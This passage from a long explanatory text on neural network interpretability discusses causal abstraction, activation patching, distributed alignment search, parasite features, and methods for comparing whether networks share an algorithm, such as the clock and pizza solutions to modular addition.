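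The network and the circuit can still disagree in states that no input produces. Suppose we force both of the first two units to 1 while the second pair matches. The units are equal, so B₁ would be 1 and the circuit would answer yes. But p is now 2, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network answers no. No input turns on both units at once, and the definition lets us leave such states untranslated. A constructive abstraction therefore covers the states that a network can reach from its inputs and may leave out the rest.

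### Dividing a network differently

Trained networks rarely divide into such neat groups. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow a step before the grouping, called a translation, that replaces the variables with new ones carrying exactly the same information. For example, two numbers can be replaced by their sum and their difference. Raising the sum while keeping the difference fixed changes both original numbers, so a simple intervention on the new variables may be a more complicated one on the old variables.

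H is an abstraction under translation of L if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L. Geiger, Harding and Icard first present this as a necessary condition for L to implement H, and later say they are inclined to accept it as an account of implementation itself.

The account allows translation between circuits that compute the answer differently. In its second example circuit, D₁ records whether the first pair matches, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four items, and the output copies D₂. Nothing in this circuit uses D₁, and no single variable records whether the second pair matches. Yet the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so we can recover B₂ and translate this circuit into the original one. The interventions are awkward, though, because setting B₁ to 1 requires fixing D₁ at 1 and also rebuilding D₂ so that it depends only on the second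 pair.

Many people would deny that the second circuit compares the pairs one at a time. Whether it counts as doing so depends on which translations we allow. If we allow all of them, a 2025 theorem implies that almost any network implements almost any algorithm for its task. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this conclusion but deny that all such implementations are explanatory.

### Swapping activity between inputs

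Nobody can try every intervention on a large network, so researchers mostly use interchange interventions, also known as activation patching. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace the activity of part of the network with the activity that part has on another input, the source.

Let the base be 0, 0, 0, 1, where only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. Let the source be any input whose first pair is 1, 0, which sets the first two units to 1 and 0. If we copy these values into the run on the base, p becomes 1, q is still 1, and the network's answer changes to yes. The circuit's answer also changes to yes, because setting B₁ to 0 when B₂ is already 0 makes them equal. Because the copied values come from a real input, the two units are never both on.

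Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If the base and source are always the same input, this is ordinary accuracy. The larger hand-built network in *Causal Abstraction* takes three shapes instead of two values, which gives 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of base and source for each intermediate variable. Swapping both variables at once, with a separate source for each, gives 531,441 more. The network matches the algorithm on all of these combinations.

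Lower scores are harder to interpret. If half of the inputs have a matching first pair, a random source has the same value of B₁ as the base half of the time, and in those cases the algorithm predicts no change. Swapping activity that has no effect on the output would therefore score 50 per cent.

A perfect score can also be uninformative. Suppose a recurrent network solves parity on all strings, and we replace its whole vector after one prefix with its vector after another. The network carries forward nothing but this vector, so it must answer as it would for the second prefix followed by the remaining letters. The parity machine gives the same answer, so accuracy is 100 per cent however the network works internally. We learn something only if we swap part of the vector.

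### Finding the right directions

The part that matters may not be a set of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that computes "x and y" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two internal numbers:

- h₁ = 0.94x − 0.34y
- h₂ = 0.34x + 0.94y

The network outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. This happens only when x = y = 1, where the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network is always right.

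The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so h₁ and h₂ each mix x and y. Take the base x = 0, y = 1 and the source x = 1, y = 1. If h₁ stood for x alone, copying it from the source would change the answer to yes. But h₁ becomes 0.60, h₂ stays at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is too small. Rotating back recovers x as 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y as 0.94h₂ − 0.34h₁, up to rounding. Copying this value of x from the source and then returning to the original coordinates gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, and the answer is yes.

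In larger networks nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds one by gradient descent. It rotates an internal vector, swaps some of the rotated coordinates with those from a source input, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the network's answer with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, while the network's weights stay fixed. A later extension, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies to the language model Alpaca, also learns how many coordinates each variable needs, which researchers previously had to find by trial and error.

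Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary feed-forward network on the pairs task until it solved the task perfectly. They did not build the circuit into the network, and no circuit was apparent from its weights. After a learned rotation, some coordinates matched B₁ and others matched B₂, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. Without the rotation, no sets of units matched the two variables. The network seems to have acquired its variables in training, which Berent and Marcus thought did not happen.

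A second experiment shows why the accuracy figure isn't enough. Geiger, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences that differed in a single word, such as *dog* and *mammal*. They again found a perfect match, this time to an algorithm with a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But the matching part of the network contained two separate representations, one for each word. Swapping both representations also swaps the relation between the words, so the test came out perfectly even though that part of the network had not yet computed the relation. In the pairs network, by contrast, the coordinates for B₁ held only the result of the comparison and could not be split into one representation for each item.

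The same check would reveal the list of letters in a transformer. We could replace all the vectors near the input for the first half of one string with those from another string and get the answers that the parity machine predicts, but those vectors split into separate records of each letter.

### When a part of a network represents something

If the network implements the circuit, we might also say that some part of the network represents the second pair as matching. Geiger, Harding and Icard give three conditions for saying this. The part must carry information about whether the pair matches, the network must use that information to do the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the pair.

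In the small network, the third and fourth units meet all three conditions. They are both 0 exactly when the second pair matches, and the later layers rely on them. If we force one of them to 1 when the pair matches, the network treats the pair as mismatched and gives the wrong answer. A probe, which is a small model trained to read a property off a network's internal vectors, tests only the first condition, so it can succeed even if the network never uses that property. For example, D₁ in the second circuit carries perfect information about the first pair but has no effect on the output.

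Some philosophers hold that a system implements an algorithm only if its states also represent what the algorithm's states represent. Jerry Fodor's slogan for this kind of view was "no computation without representation". The push-button lamp from earlier behaves like the parity machine, but it may not represent the number of presses as odd.

Geiger, Harding and Icard allow for this demand, but they suggest that a network with the right causal structure often has the right content too. If the inputs and outputs already have meanings, B₂ means "these two are the same" because of its place in the circuit, and whatever corresponds to B₂ in the network inherits that meaning. This is plausible for grammars, since something counts as a noun phrase largely because of how the rules treat it. However, the meaning can belong to something rather abstract. No unit or group of units in the trained network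 has it, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested that it could belong to a set of points in the space of possible activations.

### A network that is wrong about one input

Suppose a network matches the circuit except that it treats one pair of different items as the same, and so gives a wrong answer. We can write a second algorithm that copies the circuit but adds an exception for that pair, and this algorithm matches the network perfectly. Strictly speaking, the network therefore implements the second algorithm, and no part of the network misrepresents anything, although it is natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair.

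This is Kripke's problem about the counter that sticks at 999. To say that the network made a mistake, we have to prefer the algorithm that fits it less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention two possible reasons to do so. One is that a larger system might treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. Training does this, but once the weights are fixed, there may be nothing left to correct the error. The other is that the circuit is simpler, and simpler algorithms may better predict what a network will do next. This second reason works well when there is only one exception, but it weakens as the number of exceptions grows.

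Near matches are normal for large models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes interpretability research on these models as aiming in practice at approximate causal abstraction. To measure how close a match is, researchers choose which interventions to count, what probability to give each one, and how to score the difference between the two sides of the equation.

*Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with addition. The detailed model adds whole numbers, and the simple one adds only multiples of ten, so we translate by rounding down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25, the detailed model gives 42, which rounds down to 40, while the simple model adds 10 and 20 to get 30. The results differ by 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and otherwise they agree. The average error is therefore 4.5, but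 we can only tell in advance which sums will be wrong if we know that the errors come from carrying. Smolensky's account of approximation likewise requires us to know when a network and a grammar will disagree, not just how much they disagree on average.

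## Why a correspondence can be too easy to find

A network that evaluates 7 − 4 − 2 might hold 3 (from 7 − 4) or 6 (from 4 + 2) on the way to 1. Its answers can't show which, but an interchange intervention, which swaps in the number the network holds for another input, should. If the other input is 9 − 1 − 5, swapping in its 8 (from 9 − 1) should give 8 − 2 = 6, while swapping in its 6 (from 1 + 5) should give 7 − 6 = 1. Researchers first have to find where in the network's vectors the number sits, usually by training an alignment map. With a flexible enough map, they can find both a 3 and a 6 in the same network.

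### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this. Distributed alignment search normally looks only for rotations. Their theorem allows any reversible map at each layer, however complicated. With such maps, a network matches every algorithm for its task, on every interchange intervention, if five assumptions hold:

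1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Sentences and digital images qualify.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same vector.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some vector makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
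5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding errors. The third can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

The assumptions still exclude some cases. In the hand-built network for the pairs task, the first two units are both 0 whether the input is 0, 0 or 1, 1, so no map can always recover the first item from their layer. A flipper that reads a hundred letters goes through a hundred states, so the theorem doesn't apply when it is paired with a four-layer transformer.

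The proof works by building the algorithm into the map. Take the pairs task with items of 0 or 1, which has 16 possible inputs, and a network that keeps all 16 apart. Consider an unhelpful algorithm that stores the first item and then computes the answer from it and the other three items in one step. We number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary numbers, and let the map translate the vector for each input into its number, written twice. The first copy serves as the algorithm's variable, since anyone who has the number can look up the first item. Now we swap the first copy:

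| | First copy | Second copy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 8 | No |
| Base after the swap | 8 | 1 | To be arranged |

No input produces the code (8, 1), but we can still read both the source and the base from it. With the source's first item, the base becomes 1, 0, 0, 1, where both pairs differ, so the algorithm answers yes. We can translate (8, 1) back into any vector, so we choose one that makes the rest of the network answer yes. Once we have matched the algorithm's answer in this way for all 240 mixed codes, the network passes every test.

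The third assumption guarantees that a suitable vector exists. Small changes to that vector leave the answer the same, so infinitely many nearby vectors are also suitable. Every code can therefore have its own vector, even when a language has infinitely many sentences. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

The construction doesn't depend on how the network reaches its answers. The map contains the algorithm's response to every possible swap, and the network only turns the chosen vector into a yes or a no. For grammars, this brings back Quine's problem of whether ABC divides into AB and C or into A and BC. If we allow every map, we can't learn which division the network uses by looking inside it.

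### Maps that fit untrained networks

The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that training can find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map on a small feed-forward network that solved the pairs task more than 99 per cent of the time. The simplest kind kept the network's vectors unchanged and only chose which units to swap. The second kind rotated the vectors first. The third kind was a non-linear, ten-layer neural network whose steps can be reversed.

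With the non-linear map, the match to an algorithm that compares both pairs was nearly perfect at every layer. With rotations, the match became much worse in the network's third layer, which on its own might suggest that the network makes these comparisons early and no longer holds them separately by then.

The unhelpful algorithm that stores the first item scored near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map, about the same as guessing. The theorem suggested that a perfect map should exist, so Sutter and colleagues investigated. They ran 1.28 million random inputs through the network and never found two with the same vector, so the first item still affected the vectors. But in the third layer, the closest vectors from inputs that agreed on both comparisons were only about 0.0003 apart, against 0.015 for inputs that disagreed. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples with over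 99 per cent accuracy, but with 1.28 million it stayed at or below 55 per cent even on the training examples. They concluded that the map was probably too small to learn such a complicated function. A map of limited size can therefore still fail, as this one did on information that the network had almost discarded.

More worryingly, the most complex map reached over 80 per cent for the algorithm that compares both pairs, even though the network had random weights and had learned nothing. Simpler maps gradually improved as the network trained.

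Sutter and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. In their task, a text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and later continues "Kristi gave it to". The model should predict *Juana*. The algorithm has one variable, whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to pick the final name. They tested four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest ever learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with all four.

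The match was perfect for untrained models of every size. For the two smallest, it was worse after training. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a map for them. A map can still succeed because each swap between two different sentences can give the model a vector that produces the right name.

The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training. Rotations came close only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance.

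This suggests that rotations reveal something about the model that the eight-layer map doesn't. Sutter and colleagues find this idea appealing but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the rotations too may have learned part of the task.

If researchers allow only rotations, they may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow every map, every algorithm fits. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which a vector's direction records the symbol and its size records the symbol's position. In 2025 they knew of no non-linear variable of this kind in a large pretrained language model.

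### When gender seems to control number

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the search to rotations, or to linear maps more generally, is not a safe compromise. It begins with a thought experiment.

Suppose a language model gets English verbs right, using *is* after *the key* and *are* after *the keys*. At some layer, one direction in its vectors controls the verb, with values below zero leading to *is* and those above zero to *are*. If we add a unit to that layer that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original as long as the unit has no outgoing connections.

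Suppose the base is *the man* and the source is *the woman*. Both are singular, with a number value of −0.5, and their gender values differ by 2. A rotation can pick out the diagonal halfway between gender and number, and a swap along this diagonal raises both values by 1. The number value goes from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model now continues *the man next to the counter* with *are*.

The swap took its information from a unit that has no effect in the model and used it to push the vector in a direction unrelated to gender. As a result, the model appears to have a variable that makes verbs plural when the subject is feminine. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination of unit and direction a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and the two can be unrelated.

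A formula shows why linear maps allow this. When we swap one coordinate under a linear map, the result is

new vector = base + [r · (source − base)] w

Here r is the direction along which the map reads the difference between source and base, and w is the direction along which it writes that difference back. For a rotation, r and w must be the same, which is why the example needed a diagonal. The diagonal worked because the gap in gender was large enough to push the number value past zero. With other linear maps, w can include as much of the steering direction as needed, so even a small gap can be enough.

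Sutter and colleagues proved that a linear map can always produce a parasite feature if the model has both kinds of direction and the inputs form two compact groups that are far enough apart. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then looked for the gender rule in a real model, Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map of two of the rotated coordinates. This combined map is barely more flexible than a rotation alone, but swaps made with it had strong effects in many layers, more so than swaps made with rotations. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap with the combined map multiplied the odds in favour of the target verb by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did just as well, multiplying the odds by about 13, compared with about 12 for the combined map.

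This feature is easy to recognize as spurious, because models don't normally follow *the woman* with *are*. Parasite features are easier to mistake for real ones when the algorithm does fit the model's behavior. For example, Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers correctly about 99 per cent of the time, so it might have a variable for carrying a one. If it does, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work with rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the combined map seemed to find one.

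Sutter and colleagues then tried to make the carry change the total by amounts from 1 to 9 instead of 10. The method was at least 96.6 per cent accurate for every amount. No sensible way of adding has a carry worth 7, so the success with 10 is not good evidence of a real carry variable.

Two further tests supported this. Removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent on average. These results aren't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

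They also moved inputs around the plane formed by those two dimensions and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular diagonal. In the same test of subject-verb number agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions where the model favours singular and plural verbs. Llama may still have a carry variable, perhaps in a non-linear form that this map couldn't detect.

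### Illusions and rival algorithms

Parasite features resemble the "interpretability illusions" that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. As Sutter and colleagues explain, these illusions also combine two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, like the added gender unit. The other would affect the output but is dormant on normal inputs. Makelov and colleagues considered such swaps unfaithful to the model because they rely on directions that have no effect on its later layers.

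Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that variables a model really uses may also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. Suppose that plural subjects raise two coordinates together and that later layers use only the second. Swapping the whole variable then changes the unused first coordinate too, but the model still uses the variable through the second.

In this example, the coordinate that later layers read changes with the variable on ordinary inputs, whereas in an illusion it doesn't. We have to check whether the coordinate changes with gender, not just whether it is active. The direction for verb number is active in many ordinary sentences, but in the thought experiment it has the same value for *the man* and *the woman*. Checking for change can still mislead if two unrelated features happen to go together in the test sentences. Sutter and colleagues give conditions under which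 two directions are probably unrelated, but they don't have a general definition.

Researchers may also be unable to identify a single algorithm for a network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. This problem is separate from parasite features, because even if a network aligned with only one algorithm, that alignment could still be parasitic.

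It is sometimes harmless for a network to fit several algorithms. An algorithm that stores only whether the first pair matches is a less detailed version of one that stores both comparisons, and a network can implement both. The problem arises when the algorithms disagree about the intermediate steps. If the items in the pairs task are all 0 or 1, comparing the first item with the third and the second with the fourth always gives the same final answer as comparing the original pairs. If a network fits both algorithms equally well, the fit doesn't show which items it groups together. Similarly, two weakly equivalent grammars generate the same strings but can group the words differently.

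### What to ask of a map

One reply is to limit the map's complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a powerful enough probe can memorise the property it is supposed to detect. They proposed control tasks and penalties for complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled. A strict limit can exclude variables that a network uses, and parasite features show that even a linear map may be too permissive.

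Instead of limiting a map's complexity, researchers could report how complex it must be to reach a given accuracy. In the largest Pythia model, the necessary complexity fell as the model learned the task. This is informative, but complexity is a matter of degree, so researchers still have to decide how simple a map must be for the network to count as implementing the algorithm.

A second reply is to allow only operations on the network's own representations. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider this restriction, which would exclude the artificial codes used in the theorem's proof. But what a part of a network represents depends largely on what it does, and we often need the algorithm to describe what it does. Requiring representations to be single units or sets of units would avoid this circularity but also exclude the trained network for the pairs task, where researchers found the two comparisons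 only after a rotation.

Another option, taken by Geiger, Harding and Icard, is to accept a thin notion of implementation, on which a network may implement many algorithms, but to ask more of an explanation. They argue that questions about which maps to allow are best explored in connection with generalization and prediction. On this approach, a map that helps explain a network should let us correctly predict the effects of swaps on inputs that were not used to find the map.

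This test can expose a map that has memorised its training examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences about Juana, Kristi and others and then tested it with entirely different names, its accuracy was low. However, maps in their main experiments succeeded on new test examples, so the result depends on how different the new inputs are. Under the thin notion, the claim that a network implements a grammar also becomes too weak to be interesting by itself, and we have to rely mostly on judgements about explanation.

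Generalization doesn't rule out parasite features either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama short reviews such as "The meal was awful and disappointing" and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map to link entertainment with a positive verdict and food with a negative one, whatever the adjectives said. They then tested it on nouns and adjectives absent from its training data, including *concert* and *banquet*. The swaps still made the target verdict about 37 times more likely relative to the other one. The map generalized because the model separates entertainment from food and has a direction that steers its verdict, but the link between topic and verdict was spurious.

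It therefore helps to run the same search for an algorithm that the network almost certainly doesn't use, as Sutter and colleagues did when they looked for a carry worth 7. For a grammar, a good choice is a weakly equivalent grammar that groups the words differently. If the search finds both groupings with equally simple maps, the maps are not evidence for either grammar. If it finds only one, and that grouping still predicts the effects of swaps in longer sentences with new words, the case for that grammar is much stronger.

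## When two networks share an algorithm

The tests described so far compare a network with an algorithm that someone has written down, but researchers can also compare two networks. If two recurrent networks both recognise parity on all strings, each must keep its Even vectors apart from its Odd ones, but the two networks' vectors may look nothing alike. Whether the networks represent the rule in the same way depends on which differences we ignore.

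### Degrees of sameness

The strictest standard requires two networks to produce identical vectors for every input. Networks trained from different random weights almost never meet it, if only because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, ranks looser standards by which differences they ignore. Some ignore only the order of the units, others also ignore rotations and reflections, and the loosest of these ignore any reversible linear map, including one that stretches some directions more than others.

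One argument for ignoring linear maps is that the next layer can undo them. Suppose a layer holds the numbers x and y, and the network outputs x + y. If we multiply x by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten, the output stays the same. But *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues for ignoring only rotations and reflections, partly because these leave the course of training unchanged under common conditions, while stretching does not. Ignoring all linear maps also makes almost any two sets of vectors count as equivalent when the vectors have more numbers than there are test inputs, since a linear map can then turn one set into the other.

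The example also shows that a network's vectors and outputs can vary independently. Two networks can compute x + y from different vectors, or use the same vectors to output x + y in one and x − y in the other. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how independent vectors and outputs can be in networks with two linear layers. They could choose weights that arranged the internal vectors in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task.

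Noise in the weights removes much of this freedom. An error of 0.01 in the enlarged unit's outgoing weight changes the output by 0.1x, ten times as much as it did before the unit was enlarged. Braun and colleagues showed that networks robust to such noise must use vectors whose similarities to one another reflect the task. Two networks may therefore represent a rule similarly because that representation is robust, even though the rule allows many others.

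A different standard requires only that two networks hold the same information, in any form. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines this relative to a task. The flipper's state and the counter's total hold the same information about parity, since either one determines it, but only the total gives the number of b's. If two sets of vectors hold the same information about the whole input, they also hold the same information about every task computed from it.

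Taken literally, this standard is too loose for transformers. Transformers with random weights almost surely lose no information about their input, so any two untrained transformers would count as representing it alike. Almudévar and Ortega then count only the information that a chosen family of predictors can extract. Under this standard, two networks may differ under a linear predictor but match under a more powerful one. Researchers have the same difficulty with alignment maps.

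*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) tests whether the vectors also play the same causal role. It extends distributed alignment search to pairs of networks, copying rotated coordinates from one network into the other and checking whether the second then behaves as if it had received the first one's information. The networks read up to 20 symbols and then had to produce as many responses as they had read symbols. The swaps worked well between recurrent networks trained from different random weights, but poorly between a recurrent network and a transformer.

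Two standard similarity measures, which don't involve intervention, gave the recurrent network and the transformer misleadingly high scores. The recurrent network carries a count forward, whereas the transformer recomputes it at every step. Replacing the transformer's vector at one step therefore doesn't change the count it uses at the next.

An older causal method, model stitching, translates one network's vectors and feeds them into the later layers of another. Success is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm, because stitching replaces the whole vector. The translation needs only one usable vector for each response, and it can draw on information that the first network never uses. Grant cites work in which researchers successfully stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks.

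For recurrent networks, we can also compare how the vectors change over time. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that the arrangement of the vectors varied a lot between architectures, but the pattern of fixed points (states that don't change once the network reaches them) varied far less. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found more variety on other tasks, probably in part because it tested networks on unexpected inputs.

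### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition that wraps around at 59. The networks usually learned to place the numbers around a circle. With twelve numbers, n would sit at an angle of 30n degrees and have the vector (cos 30n°, sin 30n°).

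Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described one procedure that uses such circles. This procedure, later named the clock, adds the two angles. For 10 + 3, it adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. To do this with coordinates, the network has to multiply them, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Zhong and colleagues found that some networks seemed to use another procedure, which they called the pizza. It starts by averaging the two vectors. The point midway between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which is at an angle of 15°, and doubling this gives 30° again. The point midway between 6 and 7 is at 195°, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. Doubling 195° gives 390°, which is the same angle as 30°. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on this line, so the network only has to find which line a midpoint is on. It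 can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units, and doesn't need to multiply the inputs.

The pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. More generally, the clock gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(30°(a + b − c)), and the pizza multiplies this score by |cos(15°(a − b))|. The correct answers to four sums then get these scores:

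| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

A network can get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues limited a pizza network to one of its circles, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, while a clock network with three circles got all of them right.

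The pizza network had constant attention, which gives both numbers equal weight, while the clock network was a standard transformer. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the correct answer's score was of the distance between the two numbers. The result was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. They also compared the effects of slightly changing each number's vector. These effects were 99 per cent similar in the pizza network, as one would expect if it averages the vectors, and 33 per cent similar in the clock network. When they isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

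### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles a method from number theory, the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the answer down to numbers that lie close together on it, and a few circles together single out one number.

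McCracken and colleagues compare this with breadth-first search, which explores a network of connections outward one step at a time. It is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a queue or a linked list. On this view, the clock and the pizza are different implementations of the same algorithm.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then questioned whether the networks differ even at the lower level. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the sums that enter the first layer of ReLU units after attention. If the clock network had already added the angles, all pairs of numbers with the same total would land on the same point of a circle. Instead, the pairs filled a disc, as they did in the pizza network.

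The input to each unit explains this. For a given circle, it is roughly the sum of a wave that depends on a and one that depends on b. If the two waves have the same starting point in every unit, only the sum of the two circle vectors matters, and this sum lies in a disc. Across 703 trained models, the two waves were nearly aligned in most units, whether attention was constant or learned. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

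Some differences remain. In networks with learned attention, a few units already respond partly to the total itself. Zhong and colleagues' two measures still give different averages for the two kinds of network, but the ranges overlap, so neither measure always distinguishes them.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also suggest that all the networks they studied compute the same map, from the positions of two numbers on a circle to the position of their sum. This is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than the disc is, because any network that places numbers on circles and adds them correctly must compute that map, whatever steps it uses.

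Recent papers still use the older names. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the clock and the pizza as two algorithms, though it mentions the 2025 attempt to unify them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) says that the standard transformer uses the clock. That description now needs qualifying, because one of the original clock networks also contains the disc. The network's final scores arrange the sums roughly in a circle, but it seems to compute those scores with the pizza algorithm.

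### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers took years to describe these small networks well enough to compare them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare two networks without first working out what either does. In their terms, an interpretation is a high-level algorithm that explains a network, and any network it explains is an implementation. Two interpretations have interpretive equivalence if the same networks implement both, much as two grammars have weak equivalence if they generate the same strings.

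Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score called congruity:

1. Make variants of both networks by changing parts that don't matter for the task, so that each variant should keep its network's interpretation.
2. Check whether the first network's vectors are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the second network. If so, score 1, and otherwise 0. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn each set of vectors into the other.
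3. Do the same for the second network.
4. Repeat this n times with new variants, add up all the scores to get s, and calculate 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant in only about half of the rounds, so s/n and the congruity are both about 1. If they work differently, each should be closer to its own variant in nearly every round. For example, if this happens in 98 of 100 rounds for the first network and 95 for the second, s/n is 1.93 and the congruity is 0.07.

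But adding the two directions together can hide a difference. Suppose the first network's variants are tightly clustered and the second network's variants are scattered widely around them. The first network might then always be closer to its own variant, while the second network is never closer to its own. Then s/n is 1 and the congruity is a perfect 1, although the two sets of variants are easy to tell apart.

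To test the score on cases with a known answer, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four begin by sorting the list. After sorting, one checks that odd and even numbers alternate, for instance, and another checks that all neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount. The other two look for duplicates without sorting, one of them by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list.

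Sun and Toneva turned each procedure into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers, so that interventions affected the variants and the original in the same way. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between that group and the other two procedures, so the score seems to detect partial similarities too. But Sun and Toneva assembled the procedures from ready-made subroutines, so the similarity within the sorting group may partly reflect a shared way of building a sorter. Networks that had learned to sort independently might be less alike.

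Their second test gave language models the same task that Sutter and colleagues used, in which a model completes "Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit (the parts of the network responsible for a behaviour) for this task, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the activity of attention heads outside the circuit with those heads' activity on a sentence with the names swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them.

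This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in the same family share training data and much of their design, which could also make their vectors similar. A harder test would compare models from one family that use different circuits, or models from different families that use the same one. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly congruent with GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only suggest a reason.

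A third experiment compared GPT-2 with itself on two tasks, naming parts of speech and predicting the next word or punctuation mark. The average congruity was 0.48. It was higher when the next symbol was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, which Sun and Toneva had expected to depend mostly on syntax, but not when the next symbol was an article or a preposition. The overall average was higher than the 0.43 within the sorting group, so scores don't seem comparable across experiments.

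### Do similar vectors show a shared algorithm?

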